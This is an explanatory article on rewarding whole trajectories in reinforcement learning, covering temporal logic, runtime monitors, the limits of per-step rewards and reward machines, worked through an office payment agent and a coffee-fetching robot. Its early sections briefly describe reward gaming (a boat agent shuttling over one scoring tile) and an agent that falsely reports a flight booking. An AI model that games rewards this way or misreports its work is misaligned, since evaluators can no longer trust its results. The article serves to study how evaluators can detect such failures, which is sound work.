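# Rewarding what happens over a whole trajectory when evaluators see only single moments

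## What single moments show and what they leave out

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a number, called the reward. Over many attempts it learns to favour the actions that bring more reward. A person or a program has to assign the rewards, and it is often easiest to score a single moment, such as one position of a robot, one frame of a video or one message in a conversation.

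Much of what people want from such a system depends on more than one moment. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) describes a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. A picture of the patient swallowing a pill looks the same whether the pill is the right dose or the second one that hour.

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one run of a system. A *trace* is the recorded part of it that an evaluator can read, such as a log or a transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing AI systems that act through software tools, uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms. Distinguishing a trace from a trajectory is useful because a trajectory can include events missing from the trace, such as a payment that was never logged. A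 *snapshot evaluator* is a person, model or program that scores one moment without access to what came before or after.

A *per-step reward*, or Markov reward, depends only on the current state, action or transition. The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes rewards of this kind, so whatever bears on the reward has to be part of the current state. A reward that depends on the history as well is *non-Markovian*. Either way, the agent's aim is to maximise the *return*, the sum of rewards over the whole trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

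return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes immediately, 0.9 after one step, and about 0.35 after ten steps.

*Reward hacking* means collecting a high return without doing what the designer intended. Alechina and Logan, in the lecture slides *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, call it reward gaming and illustrate it with a toy boat race. The agent earned 3 points whenever it entered an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and lost a little for moving the wrong way round the course. It learned to move back and forth over one tile. Each time it scored, it was sailing correctly, so an evaluator would have to see the sequence of moves to tell that the boat was making no progress. The designer could close this loophole by rewarding only a finished lap, but the agent would then need a very large number of attempts to learn anything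 and might not learn the task at all.

### An agent that may pay

In this example, an office agent can do one of three things at each step: idle, get a manager's approval, or pay a supplier's bill. It must not pay before getting approval. We can compare two three-step runs.

- approve, pay, idle
- pay, approve, idle

A snapshot evaluator that looks only at the payment step sees the same event in both runs. One that looks only at the end also sees no difference, because in both runs an approval is on file and the supplier has the money. Checking the final result is therefore also a kind of snapshot, though people tend to think of it as judging the whole run.

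Final results matter. Anthropic's guide separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment, because a booking agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Checking the database catches the false claim but doesn't show the order in which the agent acted. The same guide sketches a test for a customer-service agent that must verify the customer's identity, process the refund and send a confirmation. A checker that only confirmed that all three actions happened would pass an agent that sent the money before asking for identification.

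Discounting can make matters worse by pushing the agent towards breaking the rule. Suppose the evaluator gives 1 for a payment and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9. The run that waits for approval earns 0.9, while the run that pays at once earns 1. A penalty for unapproved payments would fix this if the state recorded whether approval had come, which takes one extra bit of memory in this office. Thiébaux and colleagues describe the general remedy of adding just enough history to the state. Without such memory, some rules about order cannot be expressed by any per-step reward.

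Besides order, this small office can illustrate two other kinds of property. The first is *consistency over time*. If the agent also makes statements to the supplier, it should not call the bill genuine and later call it fake. Either statement might pass inspection alone, but the two contradict each other. The second is *commitment*, an obligation that arises at one point in a run and falls due later. Suppose that obtaining approval also counts as promising the supplier that the bill will be paid. An agent that obtains approval and then idles forever breaks that promise without taking a single bad step, because idling is permissible each time.

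### Rules about sequences

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences. Its basic vocabulary is a set of plain facts, such as *pay* or *approve*, each true or false at a given step. It joins them with the usual signs for "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time:

- **Next**, X p: p holds at the following step.
- **Always**, G p: p holds at this step and at every later one.
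- **Eventually**, F p: p holds at this step or at some later one.
- **Until**, p U q: q holds at this step or at some later one, and p holds at every step before that.

Many authors write ○, □ and ◇ for X, G and F. F and G can be defined using "until", since F p is the same as "true U p", and G p is the same as ¬F ¬p.

The obvious formula for the payment rule is ¬pay U approve. It is slightly too strong. Because "until" requires its right-hand side to come true at some point, an agent that idles for ever violates the formula, although it has never paid without permission. A weaker version, written W, removes that requirement: p W q holds if p U q holds or if p simply holds for ever. So the order rule becomes

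¬pay W approve

This is the "precedence" entry in Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of ready-made formulas for common requirements. It is easy to overlook that the formula lets a single approval cover every later payment. If each payment needs its own approval, the rule also needs G(pay → X(¬pay W approve)), which restarts the prohibition after every payment.

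For consistency, the catalogue's pattern for "absence after an event" gives

G(genuine → G ¬fake)

Read literally, this also rules out honest corrections. If the manager discovers a forged letterhead, the agent should change its statement. A longer pattern in the same catalogue allows this by lifting the prohibition once new evidence arrives: G((genuine ∧ ¬evidence) → (¬fake W evidence)). The logic doesn't help with the hard part, which is deciding what should count as evidence.

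The commitment is an instance of the "response" pattern:

G(approve → F pay)

The formula "every approval has a payment at some later point" does not require a separate payment for each approval, so two approvals followed by one payment satisfy it. Anyone who wants one payment per approval has to give each bill its own label.

Evaluating any of these formulas requires knowing whether *pay* or *fake* is true at a given step. This information comes from the *labelling function*, which Alechina and Logan define in *Lecture 2* of the same course as a map from a state, an action and the resulting state to a set of events. Labelling is trivial in the toy office. With video or free conversation, the labelling function may be a fallible model, and a correct formula can then be evaluated on events that did not happen.

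### Finished runs and growing ones

An evaluator who waits until a run is over can answer yes or no. For tasks with a clear end, Alechina and Logan use a version of LTL for finite traces, in which "eventually" means "by the last step". Because the last step has no successor, the ordinary "next" (X p) is false there, while an additional "weak next" is true. Under this reading, the finished run "approve, idle, idle" violates the commitment because the supplier had not received the money by the last step.

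For someone watching the run as it happens, however, the payment may still come after the same three steps. Computer scientists study this situation as runtime verification. Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, describes how engineers derive a monitor, typically an automaton, from a formal property and use it to check an execution, either live or from a recording. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, argue that live monitoring should not use the logic of finished runs, because the behaviour continues after the observation stops.

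Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, set out a logic with three verdicts for a growing trace:

- **satisfied for good**, if every possible continuation satisfies the formula;
- **violated for good**, if no possible continuation does;
- **open** (their word is "inconclusive"), if some continuations do and others do not.

Bauer and colleagues' worked example has the same form as the payment rule. A program must not start a parallel thread before it has finished initialising, or ¬spawn U init. Their monitor has only three states. Applied to the payment rule, it starts in "open" and stays there while the agent idles. An approval moves it to "satisfied for good", and a payment moves it to "violated for good". Bauer and colleagues argue that having only two verdicts would mislead. With only yes and no, a monitor would have to class an idling agent either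 as compliant, when it might pay without permission a moment later, or as a violator, when it has done nothing. Under their definition, the monitor also changes its verdict at the earliest step at which every possible continuation would give the same result.

This monitor gives the U and W formulas the same verdict on every growing trace. The verdicts can differ once the run has ended, because an agent that idled from start to finish satisfies the weak version (W) and violates the strong one (U).

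### Safety, liveness and deadlines

For some rules the verdict never leaves "open". The distinction that explains why goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who spoke informally of safety (something bad does not happen) and liveness (something good eventually happens). Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, supplied the formal definition of liveness that became standard, alongside one of safety:

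- A property is a **safety property** if every run that violates it contains a finite point after which no continuation can repair the damage.
- A property is a **liveness property** if every partial run, whatever has happened in it so far, has some continuation that satisfies the property.

"Safety" in this sense has nothing to do with harm. One of Alpern and Schneider's safety properties is that customers are served in the order they arrived, and one of their liveness properties is that every customer eventually gets served.

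The weak form of the payment rule is a safety property, because any violation is visible at the first unapproved payment. The consistency rule is also a safety property, because any violation is visible at the contradicting statement. The strong form of the payment rule, ¬pay U approve, combines the safety property ¬pay W approve with the liveness property F approve, and is itself neither a safety property nor a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as an example of this combination, and they prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

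The rule "every promise is eventually kept", or G(approve → F pay), is a pure liveness property. If the agent obtains approval and idles for a thousand steps, the monitor cannot report a violation, because the agent could still pay at the next step. If the agent pays promptly, the monitor cannot report success, because the agent could later obtain a new approval and never pay. Amjad and colleagues give the general argument for requests and acknowledgements. Any trace could continue with only requests, which violates the rule, or with only acknowledgements, which satisfies it. A monitor for the rule is therefore useless, because it can never reach a verdict at any step of any run.

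A deadline changes this, because the rule G(approve → F≤10 pay) is a safety property. Here F≤10 pay means "pay now, or at the next step, or the one after", and so on up to ten steps ahead; it abbreviates a long chain of X's. If the tenth step after an approval passes without a payment, nothing the agent does later can undo the breach. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observes more generally that a response "eventually" is classical liveness, while a response within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety.

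| Rule | Can a growing trace show a violation? | Can it show satisfaction for good? |
|---|---|---|
| Order: ¬pay W approve | Yes, at the first unapproved payment | Yes, at an approval that precedes any payment |
| Consistency: G(genuine → G ¬fake) | Yes, at the contradicting statement | No, a contradiction can always follow |
| Commitment: G(approve → F pay) | No | No |
| Commitment with a deadline: G(approve → F≤10 pay) | Yes, ten steps after an approval without payment | No, a new approval can always follow |

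A commitment without a deadline can also be judged when the run ends, but the verdict then depends on where the run happened to stop. An agent that obtains approval on the last step fails, even if it would reliably have paid on the next one. An explicit deadline is usually better if somebody can justify the number. Ten steps is arbitrary in the office example, and a pass-or-fail verdict treats a payment on the eleventh step the same as one on the five-hundredth. *Robustness*, a signed score for the margin by which a run meets or misses a rule, can reduce this problem.

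## A grid walker told to keep one direction: what per-step rewards cannot express

Suppose an evaluator scores each of the office agent's actions separately, giving 0 for idling, a for getting approval and p for paying, and adds up the scores without discounting. The runs "approve, pay, idle" and "pay, approve, idle" both score a + p, whatever the values of a and p, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Any two runs that contain the same steps in a different order also get equal scores, however carefully the evaluator judges each step.

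This shuffle argument applies only when the state doesn't record approval. If the state had one extra bit to record it, paying with approval and paying without it would be different steps.

### Can discounting separate the runs?

Discounting breaks the tie. Two comparisons show when no choice of a and p can make every run that obeys ¬pay W approve earn more over three steps than every run that breaks it.

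- "Approve, idle, idle" obeys the rule and earns a. "Pay, idle, idle" breaks it and earns p. So a > p.
- "Approve, pay, pay" obeys the rule, because one approval covers every later payment. It earns a + γp + γ²p. "Pay, approve, approve" breaks the rule and earns p + γa + γ²a. The difference is (a − p)(1 − γ − γ²), which has to be positive.

Since a − p is positive, 1 − γ − γ² must be positive too, and that holds only for γ below about 0.62. At γ = 0.9 it equals −0.71, so no values of a and p will do. (Fixing idle at 0 loses nothing, because adding a constant to every step changes all three-step returns equally.)

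A very steep discount does work. With γ = 0.5, a = 1 and p = −1, every three-step run that obeys the rule earns at least 0 and every run that breaks it earns at most −0.25, because the first approval or payment outweighs everything after it. But *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that γ is typically 0.9 or more in practice. The resulting agent would also be useless, because it would maximise its return by getting approval at every step and never paying anyone.

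Requiring every obedient run to beat every disobedient one may be too strict, but per-step rewards also can't make "approve, then pay" the single best plan at any γ. If a > p, the agent earns more by replacing the payment with another approval. If p > a, it earns more by replacing the approval with another payment. If a = p, paying first earns just as much.

### Longer windows

An evaluator that sees the last k steps can catch more. With k = 2, it can reward a payment that comes directly after an approval. But it can fail when the two events are further apart. Suppose one run has k idle steps, an approval, k idle steps, a payment and k more idle steps, and a second run swaps the approval and the payment. No window of k steps contains both events, so the evaluator sees the same collection of windows in both runs, only in a different order, and the undiscounted totals are equal.

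The discounted proof also carries over if each run starts with k − 1 idle steps and k − 1 more follow each of the three actions, so that γᵏ replaces γ. At γ = 0.99, the contradiction arises for every window of up to 47 steps. The extra bit of memory works for a gap of any length.

### The grid walker

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied the limits of per-step rewards in general. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent, Bob, only through a per-step reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and theirs pick one definite action for each of finitely many states. Alice can define her task in three ways:

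- **A set of acceptable policies.** Each of them must earn a higher expected return from the start state than any policy outside the set. In the stricter version, the acceptable policies must also tie with one another.
- **A partial ordering of policies.** Alice might mark some policies as great, some as good and some as bad, and leave the rest unranked.
- **A partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length.** This can convey a task such as reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least a subgoal in under twenty.

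Their main theorem is that, for each of these three notions, there are worlds and tasks for which no per-step reward works.

One of their examples is a walker on a grid who may choose any direction but must keep to it. The state is the walker's position (x, y), and the acceptable policies are "always left", "always up", "always right" and "always down". Any single move is acceptable, so an evaluator who sees only one move has no reason to object.

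No reward can express this task, as an observation from their proofs shows. Suppose some reward did. If "always up" were not optimal in every cell, changing its move in one suitable cell would give a policy that earns at least as much from the start. But the changed policy is not one of the four, so it must earn less. "Always up" must therefore be optimal in every cell, and so must the other three policies by the same reasoning. All four moves are then optimal in every cell, so a walker who zigzags earns as much as one who goes straight, which contradicts the assumption.

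Adding the direction of the last move to the state solves the problem, because the evaluator can then subtract a point for every turn. A window of two steps is enough here because any breach can be detected from two consecutive moves. The payment rule is harder because any number of idle steps can separate the approval from the payment.

Abel and colleagues prove the theorem with an even smaller world, which has two states and two actions. Alice wants Bob to use each action in exactly one state, and doesn't mind which goes where. This is the pattern of the logical function XOR, or "exclusive or". If both acceptable policies are optimal, then each action is optimal in each state, so the two policies that repeat an action are optimal as well. The arithmetic is easy to check for two-step trajectories that pass through state 0 and then state 1. Write R(0,1) for the reward for action 1 in state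 0, and so on:

- good trajectories: R(0,1) + γR(1,2) and R(0,2) + γR(1,1)
- bad trajectories: R(0,1) + γR(1,1) and R(0,2) + γR(1,2)

The two good returns have the same sum as the two bad ones, so they cannot both be higher than either bad one. Changing γ does not help, and Abel and colleagues show that changing where the actions lead does not either.

Some of the impossible tasks are less troubling. In another of their worlds, Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches, and no reward can express that preference. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) reply that two policies with identical outcomes should count as equally good.

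### Testing a task by linear programming

For a given world and task, a computer can decide whether a suitable reward exists. Abel and colleagues first calculate how often each policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each of these counts by the reward for its pair and adding the results gives the policy's expected return. The returns are therefore linear in the unknown rewards, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality. They then use linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of such inequalities, to search for rewards that satisfy all of them by the largest possible margin. If the best margin is zero, no per-step reward expresses the task. The three-step office proof is a small example in which two inequalities contradict each other.

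For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only needs to compare them with the bad policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, because any series of one-state improvements from a bad policy to the best one passes through one of these. The procedure takes polynomial time if the rewards can be any real numbers. If they must come from a short fixed list such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

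Abel and colleagues used this algorithm to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. For each data point they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions and with γ = 0.95. They varied the size of the world, the discount, the randomness of the transitions, and the number and variety of the acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, rewards could express only some of the tasks. The expressible share was higher when acceptable policies did not have to tie, and it fell most strikingly as the acceptable policies became less alike.

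Nobody would want most of these random tasks, so the shares are a poor guide to how often a working designer will run into the problem. The effect of variety is more informative, because many rules about consistency have the same form as "any direction, as long as you keep to it", a task whose acceptable policies differ in every cell.

### Trade-offs, gambles and keeping options open

How serious these limits are depends on what it means to "express" a task. Skalse and Abate point out that if it only means making one chosen policy the best, a per-step reward can do this for any deterministic policy that looks only at the current state. They use a stricter definition, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly. Training in a complex world rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the flawed ones matters. The easier definition does not help the office agent anyway, because "approve,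 then pay" requires different actions in the same state.

With this stricter definition, Skalse and Abate examine three classes of task and find that per-step rewards can express almost none of them.

In *multi-objective* tasks, the designer balances several rewards, such as speed and safety. A single per-step reward can reproduce the designer's ranking only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of those rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes "safety first, with speed only to break ties" and "raise whichever of the two is lower". Under the second rule, the best next action can depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected.

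Per-step rewards have a similar problem with *risk-sensitive* tasks. Most people would take $900,000 for certain over a 50% chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth more on average. Economists usually model this preference with a utility function that flattens as wealth grows. Skalse and Abate prove that a per-step reward cannot reproduce this flattening when γ is at least 0.5. If two per-step rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, the return from one is a rescaled and shifted version of the return from the other.

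*Modal* tasks concern what the agent could do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one known world, a designer can list the states from which return is impossible and penalise them. But if a task really depends on what is possible, no single reward works in every world, and Skalse and Abate argue that listing the states by hand defeats the purpose of an agent that learns in unknown surroundings. Rewarding the whole trajectory would not solve this problem either, because a complete recording of a run shows whether the agent went back, but not whether it could have. LTL formulas have the same limitation because they describe only what happens in a run.

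### Comparing ways to state a goal

If per-step rewards fall short, we can look for a language that expresses everything they can and more. Subramani, Williams and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating a goal and proved, for each of the 289 ordered pairs, whether the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. One of the four that matter most here is the *reward machine*, a finite automaton whose internal state determines the current reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as having enough memory to turn a non-Markovian reward into a Markovian one.

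| Way of stating the goal | What the agent maximises | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step reward | Expected discounted return | The two-state XOR task |
| Reward machine | Expected discounted return, with rewards that depend on the machine's state | Rankings that require a sudden jump in score after a tiny change in policy |
| LTL formula | Probability that the run satisfies the formula | A strict first, second and third place among deterministic policies in a deterministic world |
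| Long-run average reward | Average reward per step over an endless run | Differences confined to the opening steps |

The sudden jump is clearest with a rule like "never do this". Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule at each step of an endless run. It will almost certainly break the rule eventually, so the probability of satisfying the formula drops from 1 to 0. With a discounted penalty of 1 per breach and γ = 0.9, the expected loss is only 0.01. The LTL score matches the meaning of "never", but it is 0 whether the chance of a breach is 1% or 0.1% per step, which makes it hard to learn from.

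Subramani and colleagues prove that per-step rewards and LTL formulas scored as true or false can each express rankings that the other cannot, so an LTL formula is not simply a stronger kind of reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists temporal logic as more expressive than per-step reward, but the work it cites for that entry is about reward machines, which can express everything a per-step reward can. Subramani and colleagues conclude that none of the 17 formalisms is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

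Their comparison covers only policies that look at the current state, which leaves out any agent that remembers its approval. An appendix notes that a reward machine can distinguish between two history-dependent policies even when they make every transition equally often, with later transitions discounted. For example, two walkers on a featureless plain, where position is not part of the state, each flip a coin to choose left or right for their first move. One then repeats the move, and the other reverses it. At each step, both walkers are equally likely to go left or right, so every per-step reward gives them the same expected return, with or without discounting, even though only one of them keeps its direction.

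### The reward hypothesis and the memory reply

These results bear on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* (2004), the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues asked what must be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold.

They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles over histories. If the preferences satisfy four classic axioms of rational choice, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, then some utility function u gives each whole history a number, and better gambles have higher expected utility. The reward for a step can then be the change in utility that the step brings about:

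reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These changes add up to the utility of the whole run. In the office, u could be 0 while the agent obeys the payment rule and −1 from its first unapproved payment onward. The agent would lose one point when it made that payment and none at any other time. In this sense the shuffle argument doesn't refute Sutton's hypothesis, but only because the evaluator knows the history.

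Bowling and colleagues prove that the reward can depend on the latest step alone only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom. Roughly, adding the same step before two possible continuations may weaken the preference between them but must not reverse it. The office agent's task violates this axiom, at least if the designer wants the bill paid. Idling is better than paying without approval, but adding an approval before both makes paying better than idling.

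Their version of the hypothesis also lets the discount vary from step to step, which is enough to express the bare payment rule. Suppose each payment earns −1, everything else earns 0, and the discount falls from 1 to 0 at the first approval. Every run that obeys the rule then earns 0, and every run that breaks it earns less. The running product of the discounts records whether approval has come, so it serves as the missing bit of memory. But it also reduces all later rewards to zero, so the agent has no reason to pay the bill.

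Defenders of the hypothesis can therefore reply that these failures come from a badly chosen state, and that the designer should add whatever history matters to it. Bowling and colleagues recommend this for a risk-sensitive example. They also report that *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolved the XOR case by constructing a richer state.

The reply is correct for the payment rule and the grid walker, but it does not cover every goal. One exception is "maximise output while keeping expected accidents below a limit". A reckless plan that exceeds the limit can become acceptable as one half of a gamble with a safe plan, so mixing the same third option into two plans can reverse the preference between them. This violates one of the four classic axioms, so even a utility over whole histories cannot represent the goal. A defender may say that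 such preferences are irrational, but Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, are less willing to take the axioms for granted. One axiom requires a verdict on every pair of outcomes, which rules out the view that some values, such as happiness and justice, are incomparable.

The designer also has to decide how much history to add to the state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues focus on rewards without memory partly because rewards that depend on the full history become hard to learn as histories grow. The office agent has three actions, so it can produce 59,049 different ten-step histories, and an agent that treated each as a separate state would almost never see the same one twice. The payment rule needs only two states, "approved" and "not yet approved", but the designer has to know the rule in advance to find such a compact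 memory.

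## An office robot that must fetch coffee before delivering it: rewards with memory

Once a designer has stated a rule, a program can work out the memory it requires, using a method that Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove described in 1996. They attached rewards to formulas in a temporal logic of the past, which has operators such as "previously" and "since" in place of LTL's "next" and "until". *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward if it has coffee now and somebody asked for coffee earlier. For the office agent, the formula would be "pay now, and approve at some earlier step". Past-tense formulas are convenient for rewards because their truth depends only on the history so far.

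The formal name for this setting is a *non-Markovian reward decision process*. It has the same states, actions and transition probabilities as a Markov decision process, but its reward function R takes the whole sequence of states and actions so far:

R(s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, sₙ₋₁, aₙ) = the reward at step n

The next state still depends only on the current state and action. Only the reward depends on earlier events, so adding just enough history to each state solves the problem here too.

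Thiébaux and colleagues explain that every policy for these expanded states corresponds to a history-dependent policy of equal value in the original world, so the designer can use any standard planning method. Bacchus and colleagues used a lot of computation to find the smallest expansion, because their planner had to list every state. A year later they published a quicker, cruder translation for planners that can ignore irrelevant variables.

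### From a formula to an automaton

Later researchers moved to future-tense logics on finite traces. Brafman and colleagues let the designer write a list of formulas, each paired with a number. Whenever the trace so far satisfies a formula, the agent receives that formula's number as a reward. Their logic, LDLf, combines temporal operators with regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. It can express conditions such as "an even number of deliveries", which LTL on finite traces cannot. One of their patterns requires a robot to get permission before each entry to a restricted area, just as the strict version of the payment rule requires a fresh approval for every payment.

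A program turns such a formula into an automaton in three steps:

1. It builds a nondeterministic automaton, in which one event can lead to several possible next states. The number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.
2. It makes the automaton deterministic by creating one state for each combination of states that the automaton could be in. This can cause a second exponential increase.
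3. It merges states that behave identically, which takes polynomial time and gives a unique smallest automaton.

Brafman and colleagues note that the result is manageable in most cases despite the double exponential. But the wording of a rule can make a large difference. To reward a delivery if somebody ordered coffee within the last ten steps, an automaton has to track only the time since the latest order, which takes 11 states. To reward it if somebody ordered coffee *exactly* ten steps ago, the automaton has to record whether an order came in at each of the last ten steps, which takes 1,024 states.

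Using several formulas at once also multiplies the number of states. Six automata with four states each have 4,096 combinations. In *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues merge the automata into one that outputs the total reward at each step. The merged automaton doesn't have to record which formula earned the reward, so it is never larger than the full combination and can be exponentially smaller.

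They also let the designer attach rewards to a monitor's verdicts. They split "open" into "temporarily true" and "temporarily false". The payment rule is temporarily true while an agent idles before approval, and temporarily false while the agent has approval but has not yet paid. A designer could give a small penalty for each step of delay and a large one for a permanent breach. Tracking all four verdicts needs no more states than tracking satisfaction alone.

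### The coffee machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed *reward machines* in 2018. A designer can write one directly or compile it from a formula. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it over a set of events, with these parts:

- a finite set U of internal states, with a starting state u₀, and a separate set of end states;
- a transition function δᵤ, which takes the current internal state and the events at this step and returns the next internal state;
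- a reward function δᵣ, which assigns to each internal state an ordinary per-step reward. In a *simple* reward machine, δᵣ just gives a number for each internal state and set of events.

Their running example is an office laid out as a grid. The robot moves one cell at a time, picks up coffee by entering a coffee cell, delivers it by entering the office cell, and breaks any decoration it steps on. A labelling function turns each move into a set of events. The machine for "deliver coffee without breaking anything" has two internal states:

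- **u₀, no coffee yet.** Coffee moves the machine to u₁, and a broken decoration ends the run. Anything else, including arrival at the office, leaves the machine in u₀. The reward is always 0.
- **u₁, coffee in hand.** Arrival at the office ends the run with a reward of 1. A broken decoration ends it with 0. Anything else leaves the machine in u₁ with 0.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, use a layout in which the coffee is one cell to the left of the robot's starting cell and the office is two cells below it. Here are two ways to begin:

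| Run | Moves | Events | Machine states | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee first | left, right, down, down | coffee, none, none, office | u₀, u₁, u₁, u₁, end | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Office first | down, down | none, office | u₀, u₀, u₀ | 0, 0 |

Both runs finish with the same move, one step down into the office. A snapshot evaluator would have to give that move the same score in each run, but the machine gives 1 to the robot with coffee and 0 to the robot without it. The robot without coffee can still get the reward of 1 if it goes back for the coffee and brings it to the office, but on the eighth move instead of the fourth. With γ = 0.9, its discounted return is then 0.48, against 0.73 for fetching the coffee first.

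### Who has to remember the coffee

The robot's cell alone does not determine the reward, but the cell and the machine's internal state together do. Suppose the world is in state s and the machine in state u. The robot takes action a, which moves the world to s′. The labelling function L reports the events, and the machine moves to

u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′))

The probability of going from the pair (s, u) to the pair (s′, u′) is the world's probability of going from s to s′ if u′ is the state the machine moves to, and zero otherwise. This *product construction* gives an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are pairs, so any algorithm that finds the best policy in such a process also works here. Parac and colleagues' grid has 108 cells, so the coffee task needs 216 pairs plus the end states.

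The robot needs the memory because it passes through its starting cell twice. It should go left the first time and down the second, but a fixed rule based only on the cell would give the same move both times.

The evaluator needs memory too, which is less obvious. Suppose a robot remembers everything it has done, but the evaluator gives 1 for any arrival at the office. Going straight there earns 0.9, and fetching coffee on the way earns 0.73. The robot's memory shows that it has no coffee, but the reward gives it no reason to fetch any. Giving the robot more memory can't fix this, because the problem is in what the evaluator rewards.

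Once the evaluator has the memory, sharing it with the agent helps. Parac and colleagues also trained a recurrent neural network, which has to learn its own summary of the past. It received the correct history-dependent reward but not the machine's state, and it never solved the coffee task consistently, even with perfect sensors. Agents that received the machine's state did solve it. This comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage, because those agents also received extra rewards for partial progress, and the recurrent network did solve some tasks in another simulated world, though more slowly.

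### Learning faster by exposing the machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues see little reason to hide the reward's structure from the learning algorithm, since somebody has to program the reward anyway. Their most successful method is *counterfactual experience*. After each move, the algorithm computes the reward and next machine state that would have followed from every possible machine state, and learns from all of these cases at once.

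In the office-first run, the robot arrives without coffee and earns nothing. An ordinary algorithm learns from this only that the office is useless in u₀. The counterfactual algorithm also records that the same move would have earned 1 in u₁, so by the time the robot finds the coffee, it has already learned something about the way to the office. These extra cases are exact because the machine's rules are known and its state doesn't affect how the world changes. With a simple table of values, the method still converges to the best policy.

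Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the counterfactual method on a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints. The robot earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two locations and had 1,000 time steps. By the end of training, it completed about 9 laps in that time, averaged over 20 runs. A standard algorithm that also received the machine's state was no better than random after 30 million steps. Memory made the task well defined, but the reward was too rare for the standard algorithm to find.

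A third method learned a separate skill for each transition of the machine and completed about 6 laps. Each skill aimed to reach its own target as fast as possible, so the robot ran past the turning point at full speed, whereas the robot trained with the counterfactual method slowed down beforehand. The separate skills worked best on another task, a one-way run through a chain of checkpoints. The counterfactual method was unreliable there because imagining the robot at a different checkpoint seldom made a useless experience useful.

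The extra cases also make training slower. Average training time rose from 2.5 to 11.9 seconds on a single office task, and from 3.1 to 23.4 hours in a world of moving coloured balls with ten tasks to learn together.

Another way to use the machine is *reward shaping*, which pays the agent for progress before it finishes. The designer gives each machine state u a number Φ(u), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from u to u′:

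γΦ(u′) − Φ(u)

For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, Toro Icarte and colleagues' method computes potentials of −0.9 for u₀, −1 for u₁ and 0 for the end states. The robot then earns 0.09 for each step without coffee and 0.1 for each step with it, which favours getting the coffee. It also earns 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration. Over a whole run, however, the discounted sum of the added terms is 0.9 whether the robot delivers the coffee, breaks something or wanders for ever, so delivery keeps its full advantage. An evaluator who inspected the shaped rewards one at a time could easily conclude that they encouraged the robot to break decorations.

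In the experiments, shaping helped the standard and counterfactual methods in the grid worlds but did not help in the continuous ones.

### What a finite machine cannot count

A reward machine with one state is an ordinary per-step reward. With more states, it can distinguish between histories whenever a finite set of regular expressions can. This covers sequences, loops, conditions and prohibitions, but not unlimited counting. The rule "never make more payments than you have received approvals" is an example. If the number of unused approvals has no limit, the machine would need infinitely many states, one for each possible number. If the office never has more than 20 unused approvals, 22 states are enough, one for each number from 0 to 20 and one for a breach. Most practical rules probably have some such cap, although the machine needs more states as the cap grows.

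Designers can also learn a machine from people's judgements of whole runs, or combine one with signal temporal logic, and later sections cover both.

### When the coffee sensor is wrong

The labelling function is a more serious weakness. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that it works perfectly, but concede that this is unrealistic in many real settings. If the function wrongly outputs "coffee", the machine moves to u₁ and will then reward the robot for reaching the office empty-handed.

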